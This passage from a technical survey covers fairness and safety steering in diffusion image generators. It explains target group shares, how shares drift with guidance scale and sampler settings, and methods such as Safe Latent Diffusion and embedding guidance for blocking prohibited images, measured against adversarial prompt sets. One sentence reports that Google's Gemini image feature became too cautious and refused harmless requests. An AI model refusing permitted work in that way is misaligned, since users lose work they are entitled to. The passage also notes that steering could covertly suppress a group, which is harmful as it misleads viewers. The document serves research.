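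The figure for gender averages 0.20 but varies widely between occupations. d'Audiffret and colleagues report 51% women among doctors and 57% among firefighters, but 71% among nurses and 77% among receptionists. They cite an earlier study of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which practically every nurse and receptionist was a woman. The sampler met its quotas exactly, assigning half of the nurses to "man". If all the nurses assigned to "woman" came out as women, then so did roughly four in ten of those assigned to "man".

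Guidance can make rare images more common, but it works poorly for images that the generator almost never produces. Methods that edit features or retrain weights can get past this limit because they change what the generator computes. An operator needs to check the share for each prompt separately, because a method that balances images of doctors may not balance images of nurses.

### Which groups to count

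All of these methods need a fixed list of groups. The gender experiments use two, and Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't describe gender accurately. They tried instructions with the word "non-binary", but Stable Diffusion responded unreliably, and the available classifiers couldn't have measured the result.

For race, the CelebA-HQ experiments sort every face into Black or white, while the Stable Diffusion comparison uses white, Black, Asian and Indian. The target shares of the listed groups add up to one, so the sampler assigns every image to one of them and steers it towards that group. The four-group list has no quota for Latino or Middle Eastern people, so a batch could leave them out altogether and still match the target exactly, with a discrepancy of zero.

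The classifiers used to count each group also make mistakes, and they make more for some groups than for others, so a batch they count as half one group may not actually be half that group.

### Which share to aim for

Nearly all the published tests use equal shares as the target, and the usual form of FD measures distance from an even split. A generator that hit a 20% target exactly would therefore score 0.42 on it.

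Other targets are defensible. An operator could match the share of women in an occupation in the user's country, which is the natural choice for illustrating a labour market report. Friedrich and colleagues mention this option and also argue that showing a higher share of women than the job actually has could be right for an advertisement meant to encourage them. They don't recommend a particular proportion.

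Leaving the generator unsteered is also a choice of target, and it isn't neutral. Friedrich and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's output with 1.83 million of its training images and found that the share of women was more skewed than in the training data for 56% of occupations, less skewed for 22%, and roughly the same for the remaining 22%. The shares also change with the guidance scale, so an unsteered generator has no single fixed set of proportions.

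Sometimes the purpose of the images determines the right target share. Parihar and colleagues trained a race classifier on 10,000 images of white people and 1,000 of Black people, then used steering to generate 9,000 more images of Black people. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% for Black women and from 70% to 91% for Black men, and fell by about two points for white people. The right target for the generated images was far from an even split because they had to fill the gap in the training set.

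### When a target should not apply

Even a sensible target is wrong for some prompts. Google ran into this in February 2024 with the image feature of its Gemini app, which was producing historically inaccurate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at the company, explained the failure that month in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.*

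According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that named a specific kind of person or historical setting. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped the feature from generating images of people while it worked on the problem.

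Google blamed its tuning and did not mention steering by a classifier's gradient, so this was not a case of classifier guidance. But anyone who uses the methods in this section could make the same mistake, because the methods apply a given target without checking whether it suits a prompt about a particular army in a particular year. A batch that put equal numbers of every group into that army would have an FD of zero. In Fair Diffusion, this judgement belongs in the lookup table, and a table that matches only the word "soldier" would get it wrong.

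Someone could also choose a target maliciously. d'Audiffret and colleagues point out in their ethics statement that a mechanism that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero. In their method, this takes one change to a quota. Luan and colleagues add that someone could use such control to make images look balanced on some attributes while hiding other harmful properties.

Ordinary guidance away from a group would be enough to remove it, but batch steering gives finer control. An operator could cut a group's share from 30% to 10% across millions of images without any single picture looking wrong, and only someone who counted a large sample would find out.

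## How group shares change when users change the guidance scale

Many image tools let users set the guidance scale, usually to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. The setting also affects who appears in them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, used Stable Diffusion to make 1,000 images of each of four professions at each of five guidance scales. As the scale rose, the images matched their prompts better, and the more common gender's share grew. So an operator who balances a model at one scale can't assume it stays balanced at another.

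### The effect in the tilted distribution

The tilted distribution, proportional to $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$, is the easiest place to see why, although guidance does not sample from it exactly, as Chidambaram and colleagues proved. Suppose that two groups are equally common, and that a classifier for "doctor" gives every image of the first group a probability of 0.8 and every image of the second group 0.4. The first group's share is then

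$$\frac{0.8^s}{0.8^s+0.4^s}=\frac{2^s}{2^s+1},$$

which is 50% at $s=0$, 67% at $s=1$ and 89% at $s=3$. Each extra unit of scale doubles the odds in favour of the first group. If the classifier is accurate, the 67% is correct, because two thirds of the doctors in the data really do belong to the first group. The rise from 67% to 89% is exaggeration.

Suppose the operator wants an even split and retrains the generator until it gets one at $s=3$. The unguided generator then has to draw the first group one eighth as often as the second. A user who lowers the scale to 1 gets 20% from the first group, and a user who raises it to 5 gets 80%.

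In practice a classifier's output also varies within each group, so equal group averages don't guarantee equal shares when the guidance scale changes. Suppose the classifier gives 0.6 to every image in group A, while in group B it gives 0.9 to half the images and 0.3 to the other half. Both groups average 0.6, so the split is even at $s=1$. At $s=3$, the average weight is $0.6^3=0.216$ for group A and $(0.9^3+0.3^3)/2=0.378$ for group B, so group B's share rises to 64%.

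### Model bias and guidance bias

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate the error that the scale causes from the error that was there already. Let $Q^s(a)$ be the share of group $a$ among the images generated at scale $s$, $T(a)$ the target share, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ a reference scale, normally the one at which someone balanced the model. Then

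$$Q^s(a)-T(a)=\underbrace{Q^s(a)-Q^{s_{\text{ref}}}(a)}_{\text{guidance bias}}+\underbrace{Q^{s_{\text{ref}}}(a)-T(a)}_{\text{model bias}}.$$

Guidance bias is zero at the reference scale by definition. Guidance counts as fair if it stays zero at every other scale.

The equation holds for any $s_{\text{ref}}$, but the choice affects how the total bias is divided between the two terms. In the doctor example, with a target of 50%, the total bias at $s=3$ is 39 percentage points. With $s_{\text{ref}}=1$, 17 of those are model bias and 22 are guidance bias. With $s_{\text{ref}}=0$, all 39 are guidance bias. The split helps describe what a user sees when moving the slider away from a tested setting, but it doesn't identify two separate causes inside the network.

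### A condition that keeps the ratio fixed

The ratio between groups stays the same at every scale if the classifier's outputs have the same distribution in every group. Kim and colleagues adapt this condition from research on fair classifiers, where it is called Strong Demographic Parity.

The proof is short. Let $\pi_a$ be the share of group $a$ before guidance, and let $f(x)$ be the classifier's output. The tilt multiplies the weight of each image by $f(x)^s$, so the ratio of group $a$ to group $b$ becomes

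$$\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^s\mid a]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^s\mid b]}.$$

If $f$ has the same distribution in both groups, then so does $f^s$. The two averages are equal, the second fraction is 1, and the ratio is $\pi_a/\pi_b$ whatever $s$ is. The same argument works at each noise level. (For outputs between 0 and 1, the converse is also true. If the ratio never changes, the averages of $f$, $f^2$, $f^3$ and so on all match, and together these determine the distribution.)

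The condition can conflict with accuracy. If women in the data are more often blond than men, an accurate classifier for "blond" must give women higher outputs on average. With an unconditional generator, meeting the condition over all images requires a classifier that misrepresents the correlation between hair colour and gender. An operator may want this, but it departs from Bayes' rule.

The proof also concerns the tilted distribution, which real samplers do not reach. A second theorem shows that a sampler does reach it in one special case, where the clean data follow a single Gaussian, the logarithm of the guidance function is linear in the clean image, and sampling is random, with infinitely small steps and an ideal start at high noise. In the earlier example with two groups, guidance missed the tilted distribution because the cube of an average is not the average of the cubes. In this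 special case, the two differ only by a factor that is the same for every noisy image, and taking the gradient of the logarithm removes that factor. The final group shares therefore stay fixed.

No real generator meets these assumptions. Photographs are not Gaussian, and a function whose logarithm is linear grows without limit in some direction, while a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem also doesn't cover deterministic samplers such as DDIM or any error from taking a finite number of steps. For neural networks, Kim and colleagues describe the condition as approximately sufficient rather than a guarantee, so evidence that it helps must come from experiments.

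### Penalising unequal outputs

For classifier guidance, their method, StayFair, adds a penalty when training the classifier:

$$\text{loss}=\text{cross-entropy}+\lambda\,W_1.$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' outputs, the average distance one set of numbers must move to match the other. If the outputs are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for three women and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 for three men, pairing them from lowest to highest gives gaps of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which average to $W_1=0.2$. The distance is zero only when the whole distributions match, so requiring it to be zero rules out the case above, where only the averages matched.

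Outputs also depend on the noise level, so comparing a nearly clean image of a woman with a very noisy one of a man would mostly measure the difference in noise. To avoid this, each training batch draws its noise levels from a narrow window, and the pairing favours images with similar noise. The penalty compares men and women separately within each class, for example blond men with blond women. This conflicts less with accuracy than matching over all images, but when the generator is unconditional, it only approximates the condition in the proof.

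The test ran an unconditional generator of 64 × 64 pixel CelebA faces at eight guidance scales from 0 to 13. "Range" below means the highest share of women at any scale minus the lowest, in percentage points. The reference images used to compute FID have the same group shares as the target.

| Classifier training | Smiling: range | Smiling: FID | Blond: range | Blond: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.6 | 17.99 | 39.2 | 22.70 |
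| Groups sampled equally | 11.0 | 16.96 | 32.9 | 20.05 |
| Focus on the worst-performing group | 11.9 | 17.50 | 29.2 | 22.29 |
| StayFair penalty | 3.5 | 16.66 | 12.4 | 19.68 |

With the ordinary classifier, changing the guidance scale, which has nothing to do with gender, moved the share of women among faces generated as blond by 39 percentage points. The penalty removed about two thirds of that movement, and more than four fifths of the movement for smiling, which is less strongly linked to gender. Sampling the groups equally, a much simpler method, removed about half the movement for smiling but little of it for blond hair. Image quality did not get worse as measured by FID, though equal sampling scored slightly better than the penalty on blond hair when quality was measured with DINOv2 features.

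### Shifting the blank prompt

Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to retrain. StayFair changes the blank prompt instead, which Kim and colleagues call the null prompt. If $E$ is the text encoder, which turns a prompt into a list of numbers, the new blank prompt is

$$E(\varnothing_y)=E(\varnothing)+\alpha(y)\,d,$$

where $d$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from "female" to "male". Guidance pushes the image away from the blank-prompt prediction. Moving the blank prompt towards "male" therefore pushes pictures towards women, and more so at higher scales.

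The right $\alpha$ depends on the prompt. One way to find it is to try a range of values, generate images at several guidance scales for each, and keep the value for which the group shares change least across scales. A faster method is to generate only ten images, five at the lowest scale and five at the highest, count the women in each set, and look up a value that worked for prompts with similar counts. But ten images give a noisy estimate, and a wrong $\alpha$ can make the bias worse.

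The experiments covered 33 occupations at five guidance scales, with 100 images per scale for each of three random seeds. On the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 klein base model, the shifted prompt reduced the range from 15.9 to 8.4 points, averaged over occupations. It hardly changed how well the images matched the prompts, with a CLIP score of 28.17 instead of 28.18. In the published comparison for Stable Diffusion 3 over four prompt wordings, the range fell from 9.9 to 7.8 with the full search and to 8.6 with the ten-image estimate.

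But a stable share can still be very uneven. With StayFair, the average gap from an even split, measured at each occupation's worst guidance scale, fell from 43.0 to 36.6 points on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 44.3 to 36.0 on FLUX.2. A 36-point gap means a split of 86 to 14. StayFair does not correct model bias, so an operator who wants balance also needs one of the methods for setting a target share.

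Kim and colleagues tested this combination on two balanced versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one with a fine-tuned text encoder and one made with Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which edits the layers that connect the text to the image. Both used a scale of 7.5 as the reference. StayFair keeps the balanced model's prediction at that scale and uses the shifted blank prompt only for the difference between the user's scale and 7.5. They also tested the alternative of balancing the model at many scales.

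| Balancing method | Fine-tuned: range | UCE: range |
|---|---|---|
| At 7.5 only | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| At randomly drawn scales | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| A separate model for each scale | 17.9 | 30.6 |
| At 7.5, plus shifted blank prompt | 9.4 | 7.6 |

Training a separate model for each scale leaves each model with its own remaining bias. These biases can point in different directions, so a user who changes the scale switches from one bias to another. Drawing the scale at random helped the fine-tuned model, though its average bias across scales rose from 14.1 to 16.5 points. The scale also affects methods that assign a group to each image. Fair Diffusion missed its even split by more at high scales, where the prompt's guidance outweighed the guidance towards the assigned gender.

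### Which group gains

On FLUX.2, a higher guidance scale usually favoured men in male-majority occupations but mostly did not favour women in female-majority ones. Kim and colleagues took 25 occupations with US workforce statistics, worded each prompt in four ways, and compared the lowest scale with the highest. Guidance amplified the majority gender in 96.2% of the male-majority cases (50 of 52) but only 39.6% of the female-majority cases (19 of 48). In the cases where it did, men gained 18.2 points on average and women gained 13.1. On Stable Diffusion 3, guidance amplified the majority in 75.0% of male-majority cases and 70.8% of female-majority cases, a difference too small to support a strong conclusion. Some occupations also have only a slight majority, such as photography, which counts as female-majority at 50.7%.

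Their explanation is that the blank prompt on these models leans towards women. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Treat gender as the only thing that guidance changes, and let $o_y$ be the odds of a woman given the prompt and $o_\varnothing$ the odds given the blank prompt. In the tilted distribution, the odds at scale $s$ are

$$o_s=o_\varnothing\left(\frac{o_y}{o_\varnothing}\right)^{s}.$$

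Suppose plain conditional sampling ($s=1$) gives 55% women for some occupation. If the blank prompt gives 50%, the share of women rises to 73% at $s=5$. If the blank prompt gives 63%, the share falls to about 24%. So guidance moves the share away from the blank prompt's, which need not be 50%.

The measurements fit this account. On FLUX.2, the dividing line on the fitted curve was at 63% women. Occupations above it at the lowest scale tended to gain women as the scale rose, and those below it tended to lose them. On Stable Diffusion 3, the line was at 61%. After Kim and colleagues shifted the blank prompt towards "male", the lines moved to 50% and 52% respectively. The researchers suggest that the lean towards women might be a side effect of efforts to rebalance the training, but the training data are not public.

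The best evidence that guidance determines which way group shares move comes from a small model of handwritten digits, coloured red or green in known proportions. Guiding the same generator with a classifier trained on the original colours and with one trained on reversed colours shifted the colour shares in opposite directions. With classifier-free guidance, the shares at $s=1$ were within two percentage points of those in the training data. As the scale increased from there, about two thirds of the drift happened between the two lowest scales tested, so an audit that starts at a fairly high scale could miss most of the change.

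A theoretical analysis by Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, suggests that group shares are decided early in sampling. They model a prompt with several kinds of image as a mixture of Gaussians. Early on, strong guidance pulls every path towards a magnified average of the mixture, which lies nearer the larger group. Once the groups separate, guidance speeds each path towards the group it is already heading for, but by then fewer paths are heading for the smaller one. Their unconditional distribution is centred at zero and favours no group, so the model explains why minorities shrink but not why women's share falls in occupations where they are the majority.

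The pattern is less regular with more than two groups. On Stable Diffusion 3, a higher guidance scale increased the largest racial group's share for authors and reduced it for singers and scientists. A single shift of the blank prompt lowered the range for race from 20.2 to 16.0 points.

### The sampler's settings matter too

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept the trained models fixed and varied how they sampled from them. They prompted Stable Diffusion 2.1 with "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using 6 to 250 deterministic sampling steps. As the number of steps rose, the share of men went from 94.9% to 98.7%, which cut the share of women from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 77. The image quality score levelled off early, while the share of men kept rising. An operator who adds steps for slightly better pictures could therefore lose most of the women in the output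 without noticing.

Roos and colleagues also trained small models on coloured digits and on faces in which age and gender were strongly linked. Stronger guidance generally increased the bias. Adding more fresh noise during sampling also increased it, but only at intermediate noise levels. At the highest levels a digit's colour was not yet determined, and at the lowest it was already fixed. In these models, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise, but changing it in the standard DDPM sampler did not amplify the bias on faces.

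They explain the effect of using few steps by suggesting that large steps cause early errors that push some images off the path to a common result, and that later steps repair these images without returning them to that path. They suggest that fresh noise has the opposite effect, because a random jump is more likely to land on a path to the majority. Neither idea has been tested directly. The second is also incomplete, because random and deterministic samplers should produce the same group shares when the scores are exact and there is no extra guidance. In that case, each majority image would be less likely to jump to another group, but the larger number of majority images would offset this.

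Both studies found that group shares depend on the model and its settings together, including the guidance scale. Both also found an exception to the rule that guidance favours the typical case. When Roos and colleagues used strong guidance on digits in ten colours, it exaggerated the pure colours and nearly eliminated grey, even for the digit that was usually grey. Grey was the average of all the colours, so guidance pushed away from it, much as it pushes away from women when a blank prompt tends to produce them.

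Kim and colleagues vary only the scale and treat the bias that remains at the reference scale as the model's own. The lawyer experiment suggests that part of this bias comes from the sampler. Roos and colleagues ask which settings reveal what a model has learned, and lean towards a very large number of steps. By that standard, the more varied lawyers at low step counts are a product of numerical error, so using fewer steps is an unreliable way to reduce bias. They also say that changing the settings can reduce bias but not remove it. StayFair offers a more deliberate correction, but its text-to-image tests all used 28 or 30 steps, so nobody yet knows whether a blank prompt tuned at 28 steps would keep the shares stable at 10 steps.

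## Keeping prohibited content out

To enforce a ban, an operator has to guide images away from a concept instead of towards one. Reversing the sign of ordinary guidance is not enough, because the right strength depends on how likely the concept is to appear. The guidance also has to be more reliable, since even rare failures can do harm.

### Guiding away from a concept

Let $p$ be the probability that the noisy image $x_t$ will turn into an image with the unwanted concept $n$. To sample only images without the concept, Bayes' rule requires the gradient of $\log(1-p)$, which is

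$$\nabla_{x_t}\log(1-p)=-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p.$$

The correct weight on the classifier's gradient is therefore the odds of the concept. At $p=0.01$ the weight is about 0.01, at $p=0.5$ it is 1, and at $p=0.99$ it is 99.

Most tools use a fixed weight instead. In negative prompting, the generator makes an extra prediction for the unwanted concept, and the sampler subtracts the direction that leads to it:

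$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-s_n\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,n)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the user's prompt and $s_n$ is the scale for the unwanted concept. Another common version puts $n$ in place of the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed scale distorts harmless images in which the concept would never have appeared, and is often too weak when the prompt strongly steers towards the concept.

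An earlier method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, uses the odds as the weight, but near certainty a small error in the probability changes the odds a lot. If the true probability is 0.98 and the estimate is 0.99, the weight is 99 instead of 49, so implementations have to cap it. The probability is also hard to define for free text, because "not violent" doesn't describe any particular kind of image.

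Choi and colleagues replace the probability with a score based on the generator's own predictions. The score is high when the prediction for the prompt is closer to the prediction for the unwanted concept than to the blank one:

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(y)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\|^2-\|\epsilon_\theta(y)-\epsilon_\theta(n)\|^2.$$

They combine this score over the steps so far with a term for the current denoised estimate. If the total $C$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the sampler leaves the step alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to the predicted noise that brings the total down to $\tau$. The squared terms in the predicted noise cancel, so the score is linear in it and the smallest change has an exact formula:

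$$s_n=\frac{C-\tau}{k\,\|\epsilon_\theta(n)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\|^2},$$

where $k$ is the weight on the current estimate. The scale is zero for images below the threshold and then grows in proportion to the excess. In practice they multiply it by a further factor above 1, which made removal more reliable.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD; Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) added a safety term to classifier-free guidance in Stable Diffusion. Later papers usually compare their methods with SLD.

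1. **Make three predictions.** The generator predicts the noise for the user's prompt $y$, for the blank prompt, and for a safety text $n$. The safety text is a list of 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity", "drug use" and "weapons".
2. **Decide where to act.** The sampler goes through the predicted noise number by number. It acts only where the prompt's prediction minus the safety text's prediction is below a threshold $\tau$.
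3. **Set the strength.** At those places, the weight $\mu$ is the size of the difference multiplied by a large safety scale, capped at 1. Everywhere else $\mu$ is zero. (The printed formula has a maximum where the text describes a cap, so a minimum seems to be intended.)
4. **Subtract the safety term.** The guided prediction becomes

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)+s\,\Big[\epsilon_\theta(y)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)-\mu\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(n)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big)\Big].$$

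Suppose that for one number the blank prediction is 0.10 and the prompt's prediction is 0.30. At $s=7.5$, ordinary guidance gives $0.10+7.5\times0.20=1.60$. If the safety text's prediction is 0.295, it differs from the prompt's by 0.005, which is below a threshold of 0.01. With a safety scale of 1,000, the weight reaches its cap of 1, and the result is $0.10+7.5\times(0.20-0.195)$, or about 0.14, so the safety term cancels nearly all of the prompt's influence on that number. If the safety text's prediction is 0.05, the difference is 0.25, which is above the threshold, and the result stays at 1.60.

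Because the difference is signed, the test also passes wherever the prompt's prediction is far below the safety text's, so it only roughly tests whether the two predictions agree.

Two further settings limit the damage to the picture. The sampler leaves out the safety term during a warm-up period so that the overall composition can form first. Momentum adds a running average of past safety terms, which strengthens the correction where those terms keep pointing in the same direction. The average builds up even during the warm-up, so an image that starts to develop prohibited content early gets a stronger correction afterwards.

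Schramowski and colleagues offer four strength settings, which they tested on Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set they built for the purpose. They searched Lexica, a public collection of prompts that people had used with Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords in seven categories, such as hate, self-harm and illegal activity. This gave 4,703 different prompts. Only 1.5% contained toxic language, so a filter for bad words would have missed nearly all of them. The researchers generated ten images for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it. NudeNet detects nudity, and Q16 covers a wider range of content.

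| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum | Flagged on I2P | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% | – |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

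The negative prompt did about as well as Medium, and only the two strongest settings clearly beat it. The 9% at Max roughly equals the classifiers' false-positive rate, so many of those images were probably harmless, but the test can't show how many. FID got worse with each increase in strength. In a user study, however, users rated the SLD image at least as good in quality as the original 62% to 64% of the time.

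The settings also produce different kinds of images. When the unsteered model drew a nude, Medium might produce a bikini, while Strong and Max produced something more like a dress. Weak often didn't remove nudity from oil paintings, which might suit an adult artist but not a child.

SLD also reduced a bias in who appeared undressed. Schramowski and colleagues prompted the model with the names of 50 countries, each followed by the word "body". More than 75% of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35%. SLD's Strong setting cut these rates to 12% and about 9%. Countries with high rates before steering still tended to have higher rates afterwards.

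SLD has done less well in later tests. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026) counted only nudity and found that the Max setting lowered the I2P rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 9.7% to 5.3%. Adversarial prompts, which people design to get past safeguards, weaken all the methods in this section. On P4D, a published set of these prompts, Max lowered the rate only from 73% to 66%, and Medium raised it to 80%.

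The safety text is a likely weakness. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) criticizes existing safeguards for compressing many different criteria into a single text embedding. A list that ranges from theft to bodily fluids gives the generator one blended direction to avoid, which may not match any particular violation well.

### Steering by what the denoised estimate shows

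SLD never checks whether the picture contains anything prohibited. Several newer methods do, by giving the denoised estimate to an outside model at each step.

*Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) steers image generation with either CLIP or a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The vision-language model is asked, "Does this image contain revealing nudity or sexual content?" The score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and its gradient shows how to change the image. The CLIP version compares the image with 17 words related to nudity and with the names of 100 everyday objects.

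They call the log-probability of the unwanted concept an energy, and the method aims for the distribution

$$p(x\mid y)\,\exp\!\big(-s\log p(n\mid x)\big)=\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(n\mid x)^{s}}.$$

Applied exactly, this formula would also change the relative weights of harmless images. At $s=1$, an image with a one-in-a-million probability of nudity would get 1,000 times the weight of an equally likely image with a one-in-a-thousand probability. The algorithm mostly avoids this by acting only when the probability of nudity is above 50%. It then adds fresh noise and steps against the gradient, with a strength proportional to the probability.

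On four adversarial prompt sets with Stable Diffusion 1.4, steering with the vision-language model cut the share of images with nudity from 68–95% to 1–12%, and steering with CLIP cut it to 10–22%. These results are more convincing because NudeNet, which was used to detect the nudity, was not used for steering. Quality on harmless captions hardly changed, but the time per image rose from 4.0 seconds to 6.7 with CLIP and 10.3 with the vision-language model.

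Steering degraded harmless images more on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. The CLIP version cut the share of unsafe images from 57–70% to 14–22%, but FID on harmless captions nearly doubled, from 29.0 to 56.3. Tan and colleagues call this a slight degradation, which seems too generous. They also note that steering sometimes adds fine, unwanted texture.

A word list is easy to extend, and in another test Tan and colleagues suppressed up to nine named celebrities at once. But a narrow list can make other things worse. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar, 2025) also steers Stable Diffusion with a CLIP gradient that applies only above a threshold. On I2P prompts tagged for sexual content, violence or harassment, a list of four broad terms lowered detected nudity from 15.9% to 5.3%. Q16, which covers more kinds of content, flagged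 27.9% of the images, down from 30.8%.

When they used a list that covered only sexual content, nudity still fell, to 6.6%, but the share of images that Q16 flagged rose to 35.9%. They suggest that lower-quality images may look more disturbing. An operator who measured only nudity would have counted this version as a success. On harmless captions, the list of four broad terms barely changed how well images matched the text, with a similarity of 0.317 instead of 0.320.

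### Steering the text embedding

A gradient from an outside model can also change the prompt's embedding instead of the image. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compute a safety score $g$ on the denoised estimate and trace its gradient back through the generator to the text embedding $c$:

$$c\leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_{c}\,g\big(\hat{x}_0(x_t,c)\big),$$

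where $\rho$ sets the strength. The generator then denoises the image with the new embedding.

The argument for this indirect route is that guiding the image directly depends on the exact slope of $\log g$, and a safety score may rank images correctly but have the wrong slopes. In a two-dimensional example with a known answer, Na and colleagues replaced a squared distance in the score with its fourth power, which keeps the ranking but changes the slopes. Direct guidance then produced a distribution further from the correct one than embedding guidance did.

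Guiding the embedding also worked better than guiding the image directly when the captions were harmless. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, direct guidance raised the FID from an unsteered 23.2 to 26.9, while embedding guidance lowered it to 22.0. The CLIP score fell from 32.0 to 30.0 with direct guidance and to 31.1 with embedding guidance.

For nudity, the share of images that passed as safe rose from 8% to between 79% and 92%, depending on the settings. The violence results are stronger evidence because CLIP steered the images and GPT-4o graded them, whereas NudeNet did both for nudity. On 250 adversarial prompts for violence, the strictest setting raised the safe share from 4% to 77% on SDXL and from 11% to 70% on FLUX. FID on harmless captions rose by about 0.5 on SDXL and 1.2 on FLUX. The main drawback is memory use, which rose from 8 to 45 gigabytes, or 23 with lower-precision numbers, because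 the method traces the gradient through the generator.

Sakurai and colleagues save computation by changing the embedding only after they detect a problem. At every step, they use CLIP to compare the denoised estimate with each banned concept. If any similarity exceeds a threshold, the method adjusts the embedding to lower that similarity, then restarts from the same noise. Harmless images took a median of about 1.9 seconds regardless of the limit on corrections, while unsafe ones took up to 7.1.

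At the higher setting, the nudity rate on I2P fell from 9.7% to 3.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 5.9% to 2.6% for version 3.5. On four adversarial sets, the rate for version 3.5 fell from 23–54% to 5–6%. The CLIP score on harmless captions dropped slightly, from 26.3 to 26.0.

Adding more bans made the method worse at blocking nudity. When Sakurai and colleagues banned only nudity in a test on version 1.4, 23% of the images from P4D still showed it. When they also banned Mickey Mouse, Elsa and the style of Picasso, that figure rose to 34%, and FID on harmless captions rose from 13 to 27. Most of the harm came with the ban on Picasso's style. They suspect that few embeddings satisfy all the bans at once, so the correction ends up in a region where the generator works poorly.

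### Adjusting the timing and strength of existing safeguards

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) keeps an existing safeguard but changes when and how strongly it acts. The paper applies this to SLD and to SAFREE, which filters unsafe meanings out of the prompt's embedding. At each step, the method compares a possible correction with two directions, one associated with the unsafe content and one with the rest of the prompt. It then suppresses the content, suppresses it more gently to protect the rest of the prompt, or adds nothing to the original safeguard. A separate calculation determines the strength and when to stop.

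On CoPro, a set of prompts in seven categories of harm, an average of 22.3% of images were inappropriate without steering. SLD alone lowered this to 17.0%, and adding the method lowered it to 13.1%. SAFREE alone lowered it to 15.3%, and adding the method lowered it to 8.8%. The method added 0.16 seconds to the 4.9 seconds needed to generate an image. On Stable Diffusion 3, it reduced SAFREE's failure rate on one adversarial set from 27.8% to 3.8%.

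Timing seems to matter most. On the adversarial set MMA-Diffusion, SAFREE with the full method had a failure rate of 16.7%. Replacing any one of the method's five parts with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the rate to at least 39%. Restoring SAFREE's own strength and timing raised it most, to 49%.

Three of the papers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on MMA-Diffusion and used NudeNet to detect nudity in the generated images. The last two columns show results on harmless captions before and after steering.

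| Method | Unsafe, unsteered | Unsafe, steered | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, CLIP | 95.2% | 15.5% | 20.5 → 20.7 | 31.5 → 31.5 |
| Tan and colleagues, vision-language model | 95.2% | 11.5% | 20.5 → 21.1 | 31.5 → 31.2 |
| Sakurai and colleagues, higher setting | 48.4% | 6.9% | – | 25.9 → 25.3 |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* with SLD | 96.2% | 16.9% | 25.0 → 32.7 | 31.4 → 28.7 |
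| *Decoupled Safety Control* with SAFREE | 96.2% | 16.7% | 25.0 → 21.0 | 31.4 → 30.4 |

The unsteered rate is about 95% in two papers and 48% in the third, presumably because they apply NudeNet differently. The methods therefore can't be ranked by their steered rates. All three papers report large reductions, but at least one image in 15 is still unsafe on these prompts.

### Why guidance is a soft constraint

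Guidance makes prohibited images less likely but does not rule them out. The tilted distribution shows the limits of guidance under ideal conditions. Suppose 10% of the images for some prompt would be unsafe. A classifier gives a 0.99 probability of being safe to every safe image and, mistakenly, to one in fifty unsafe images. It gives the other unsafe images 0.01.

Out of 1,000 images, 900 are safe, 98 are unsafe and recognised, and 2 are unsafe and missed. Guiding towards "safe" at scale $s$ multiplies the weight of each image by its probability raised to the power $s$, so the unsafe share becomes

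$$\frac{98\times0.01^s+2\times0.99^s}{900\times0.99^s+98\times0.01^s+2\times0.99^s}.$$

| Scale $s$ | Unsafe share | Unsafe images per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.33% | 3,311 |
| 2 | 0.22% | 2,228 |
| 3 | 0.22% | 2,217 |
| Any larger scale | 0.22% | 2,217 |

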